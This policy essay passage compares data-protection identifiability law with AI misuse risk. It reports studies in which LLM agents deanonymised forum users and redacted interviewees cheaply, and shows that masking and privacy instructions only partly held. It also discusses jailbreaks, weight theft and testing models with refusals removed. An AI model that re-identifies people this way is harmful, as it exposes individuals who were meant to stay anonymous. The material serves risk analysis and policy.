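Whether a method of identification is reasonably likely to be used depends partly on its cost, and AI has reduced that cost. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 people who had linked their accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

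People who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying very hard to stay anonymous, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who are. But its low cost matters even if it often fails. If a human investigator needs two hours per person and charges $50 an hour, investigating 10,000 people would cost $1 million. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, the agent could try to identify all 10,000 for $10,000 to $40,000.

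Lermen and colleagues stress that the agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. AI mainly made the work cheaper, so it is now worth trying to identify people whom nobody would have bothered to investigate before. A court that considered hours of expert work disproportionate in 2020 might not consider a few dollars of computing disproportionate.

Researchers have also identified people in interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reported the first such attack, which identified six of the 24 scientists it targeted. Lermen and colleagues' agent later identified nine of 33. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real names, so the researchers had to judge themselves whether each match was right.

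To get around this problem, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews for *AgentDoxx*, using public facts about real people whose names they knew. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five, which included the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, correctly identified 47% to 48% of the people. Even without web search, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

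Common defences didn't work very well. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that the models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, and someone who could read the search results would have seen it.

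The models' confidence was also a good guide to whether their answers were correct. For six of the strongest combinations, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were right. An attacker could therefore run thousands of interviews through a model and follow up only the high-confidence answers.

These results probably overstate the risk to a typical interviewee. Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves on a public forum and linked to pages about their work. When they tried all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. Those 43 may still be enough to keep the dataset from being legally anonymous, because the EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it.

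The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identifying people, especially where the clues are public but scattered. It tells organisations to consider reasonably foreseeable technology as well as what exists today. A hospital that publishes interviews with its patients should therefore assume that someone will eventually search them with a better model than any now available. It can't rely on AI companies to block such searches, because people can use open-weight models.

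### What carries over to AI misuse

Neither the EDPB nor the CJEU has applied the identifiability test to people who use AI for weapons or hacking. The comparison with AI risk is an inference from their reasoning, and data protection law does not oblige AI developers to follow it. But both problems involve deciding whose abilities count when the risk depends on who obtains the data or the AI system.

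The EDPB's limit on relevant parties is the most useful idea to borrow, because AI policy has no agreed meaning for "plausible" in "worst plausible actor". A developer could count only people reasonably likely to reach the model, directly or through someone else. For the hospital's private copy of a model, that would include doctors, IT contractors and any thieves able to get past its security. If the developer published the weights, it would include almost everyone. After deciding whom to count, the developer would consider the most harmful things those people could realistically do.

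Chains of means matter just as much for AI. Suppose a skilled thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing the hospital's model and then a 20% chance of putting it online. Novices then have a 1% chance each year of getting the model this way, even though none of them could break into the hospital. A developer that considered the thief and the novices separately could miss this risk. Google's reason for choosing weaker security at its biological threshold has the same problem.

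Several of the EDPB's smaller rules also have fairly close equivalents:

| Rule for personal data | Possible equivalent for AI misuse |
|---|---|
| A recipient's means include specialists it could hire | A novice's means include modified models and jailbreaks that other people share |
| A legal ban counts for less if people are likely to break it | Laws against hacking don't make a criminal an implausible user |
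| A contract can only add to technical protection | Terms of service can't replace account checks, monitoring and secure servers |
| Organisations should leave a safety margin | Testers should allow for better tools and cheaper computing after release |

Two-stage testing also carries over to AI risk. A developer could first test a model with its refusals removed, assuming a strong attacker with full access. If the model gave no meaningful help, the developer wouldn't need to examine each group of users. If it did help, the developer would look at who could get access to it in each setting. The hospital's copy might pass this second stage while the published weights failed.

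AI companies already do something like this when they test a model without refusals and consider safeguards later. The EDPB's approach adds a clear rule that a failure in the first stage means the organisation has to look more closely. Under an equivalent rule for AI, critics couldn't use a worst-case test alone to prove that the hospital's copy was unsafe, and the developer couldn't ignore the result when deciding whether to publish the weights.

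However, passing the first stage is less reassuring for AI because developers have no equivalent of differential privacy's guarantee. They should therefore repeat the first stage when elicitation improves, even for a model that passed easily.

The EDPB applies the same logic to inference as differential privacy and uplift studies do, because it counts only the difference that a person's own record makes. For example, if a bank uses patterns in old loan records to refuse a new customer, this doesn't show that the records contain personal data about her.

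### Where the comparison fails

The identifiability test doesn't depend on how much harm would follow. If identification is unlikely enough, the data is anonymous whether it concerns someone's favourite colour or their HIV status. A test for AI misuse needs to be stricter when the possible harm is more severe. If a regulator treated a one-in-10,000 chance as insignificant, that might be acceptable for a single hospital record, but for a model that could help someone kill 100,000 people, the same chance would mean ten expected deaths.

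Under data protection law, the severity of possible harm affects how much security personal data needs, but an organisation reaches that question only if its data counts as personal. An AI regulator that followed the same order could exempt a model because a catastrophe seemed unlikely, without considering how bad it would be.

The identifiability test also classes data as either personal or not for a particular holder, which is useful in law because organisations need to know whether they have duties. The risk from an AI model comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no test would discard information that developers need, such as whether a model adds one expected death a year or a thousand. A dataset can count as personal if one party can identify one person in it, but an AI developer needs to add up the harm from every group.

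Motivation deserves more weight in assessing AI misuse than in data protection. The EDPB can reasonably be wary of relying on it, because an organisation that wrongly assumes a recipient wants to identify people will only protect the data too carefully. An AI developer that assumed every user wanted to kill people would vastly overestimate the danger, since hardly any do. The developer shouldn't trust one customer's stated intentions, but it can estimate how many people in a large group would attempt an attack.

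Nobody can reliably recall a published dataset or a published model, but the two differ in what happens after the risk assessment changes. If anonymous data becomes identifiable, the universities and companies that hold it take on legal duties, and most will probably secure or delete it. If an open-weight model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, responsible users may delete their copies, but the people who pose the greatest misuse risk will keep theirs. Periodic reassessment can therefore control much of the risk in privacy law and for hosted AI models, but not for published weights.
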